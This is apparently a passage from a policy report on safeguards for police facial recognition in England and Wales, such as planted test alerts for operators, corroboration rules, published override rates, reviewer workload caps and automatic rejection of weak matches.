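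Police software could do the same with pairs of lookalikes. The system would show an operator a false alert, then reveal that it was a test as soon as the operator answered. It would have to keep every planted alert away from officers on the street, who might otherwise stop a real person who resembled the picture. The test should use errors that face recognition software makes, because obviously different pairs would inflate everyone's score. It should also include some true pairs, so that operators can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

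Planted errors should also make reviewers expect mistakes. The Met gets about ten alerts per deployment, almost all correct. If the system planted two wrong ones, about a sixth of the alerts the operator saw would be wrong. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching baggage images kept a better standard when short retraining sessions, with common targets and full feedback, interrupted long periods with rare ones. Earlier attempts to change their habits had failed. Searching a bag differs from comparing two faces, so a police force would have to check whether the method also works for face comparison.

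Two tests at each of 240 deployments would make 480. If operators as a group missed 20% of them, the force could estimate that rate to within about four percentage points. An individual operator with a true miss rate of 20% could easily miss anywhere from 9% to 31% of 50 tests, so managers should be slow to punish or promote anyone on a few results.

The 480 tests would take about eight hours in total. Somebody would also have to collect the pairs, get permission to use the photographs and replace those that operators had started to recognise. One small national team could do this for all 43 forces.

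Testing image searches is harder, because the serious mistakes happen after the search. A force could submit a picture of a volunteer who isn't in the database and see whether an operator passes on somebody's name. It could then check whether an investigator looks for other evidence, but a supervisor would have to end the test before anyone made an arrest.

### Required corroboration

A rule on corroboration works best if it lists what investigators must do. They could first look for facts that rule the suspect out, such as the wrong height or proof that the person was in prison or abroad. People can miss even facts in plain view, as when people in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment picked a man who had been in prison during the crime. A form that requires investigators to record where the suspect was on the day of the crime might catch some of those mistakes.

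If nothing rules the person out, investigators would still need evidence linking the person to the crime before making an arrest, unless waiting would put someone in danger. Nobody has published a trial of such a rule. The best evidence comes from known wrongful arrests, where obvious facts contradicted the match. Those cases probably make the rule look more effective than it would be for suspects with no alibi.

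A quick check of 20 minutes for each of 30,000 matches a year would take 10,000 hours, or the time of five officers across England and Wales. A full day of investigation for each match would need about 120 officers. A force without enough officers for full investigations could still do the quick check on every match.

In live deployments, officers corroborate an alert by asking the person who they are. A rule should state what evidence ends the stop. For example, it could require officers to let someone go if they show two documents in a name other than the one in the alert, unless the officers have a separate reason to think the documents are false. This would take no extra staff time and would have applied to Shaun Thompson.

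### Published override rates

Each force could publish how many alerts its operators reject at the screen, how long they take to review each one, and how many accepted alerts turn out to be wrong. The software already records when an operator opens and closes an alert, so the force could export most of this data.

An override rate is easy to misread unless reviewers are also tested with planted errors. Suppose one force rejects 1% of its alerts and catches 90% of planted errors, while another rejects 10% and catches 40%. The second force looks more careful, but its review is less effective. Publishing only the override rate might also encourage operators to reject a few good matches to look careful.

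The larger problem is that forces don't publish comparable figures. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government acknowledges it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition. When an MP asked in May 2026 whether every force would have to publish data like the Met's, the policing minister pointed to the framework in the forthcoming Police Reform Bill (Jones, 2026, *Police*). That bill would be a sensible place for a reporting duty, because forces with poor results are the least likely to publish them voluntarily.

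### A cap on alerts per reviewer

A police force could limit the share of alerts that have to wait because the operator is busy. For example, it could set the limit at one in ten, and add an operator or switch off a camera when the share rises above that. This would work better than a simple limit on alerts per hour, because 30 alerts are easy to judge when they are spread across an hour but not when they arrive within ten minutes.

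The case for a cap comes from experiments in which hurried people relied more on the software and tired people accepted more wrong pairs. Police forces haven't tested where to set the cap. It would depend on how long a careful judgement takes, and forces could learn this by comparing quick and slow answers on planted errors.

At Croydon's alert rate, and allowing a minute for each alert, one operator could watch only about two sites under this cap. Nine sites would need five operators if each watched separate sites, but only two if they shared all the alerts, because one would usually be free when the other was busy. Sharing would therefore save most of the cost of the cap. The cap would also need to depend on how many officers are free on the street, since an operator's careful judgement is little use if the only available team has two minutes to talk to the person.

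### Which methods survive a budget cut

Forces would probably keep hiding the scores through most budget cuts, because they would save nothing by showing them again. Automatic reports and planted errors also cost little, but forces may still stop using them if nobody would miss them. Most forces couldn't show that they had done even the few search audits that national rules require.

The second reviewer, the full day of corroboration and the cap are easier to cut, because removing them frees staff immediately. They would last longer if forces had to switch off the technology whenever they lacked the required staff. If a force lost one of two operators sharing nine sites, half the alerts would arrive while the remaining operator was busy, and the force might not notice any harm. If the rule made it switch off seven cameras, its commander would lose arrests and have a reason to ask for the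 operator back.

An injunction is a slow way to enforce such a rule, and the government intends it for extreme cases. The Home Office pays for many of the vans, so it could more easily make funding depend on a force reporting its staffing and test results, and reclaim a van from any force that stopped reporting. Ministers could also use their power to define "meaningful human involvement" to exclude reviewers who had not been tested in the past year. A force would find either requirement harder to drop quietly than a line in its own policy.

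### Rejecting weak matches automatically

Automation could protect people if police forces used it to reject matches but not to accept them. An officer doesn't need to review a doubtful match that the machine discards, and discarding it usually has no adverse effect on the person, so the legal limits on automated decisions wouldn't normally apply. The match threshold already works this way, though it also discards some correct matches to wanted people.

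Software could also reject matches for reasons unrelated to the face. It could discard an alert if prison records show the person is in custody, or set a higher threshold when a second database search follows a failed first one. These rules depend on accurate records, and a wrong release date could let a wanted person walk past. If the software allows it, a force might keep a lower threshold for missing children, since officers who wrongly approach a child can usually correct the mistake by asking a few questions.

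Police forces would be tempted to loosen such rules when investigators wanted more leads, as police chiefs did when they loosened the national database's threshold in 2024. If forces published every change, with an estimate of how many more wrong matches it would cause, others could at least object.

Automatically rejecting low-scoring matches does not screen out close lookalikes, who score well above any threshold that still finds wanted people. Shaun Thompson was matched to a photograph of his brother, and that match might well have passed a higher threshold. Automatic rejection may also leave reviewers with fewer errors to practise on, so a force that raised its threshold would have more need to plant false matches.
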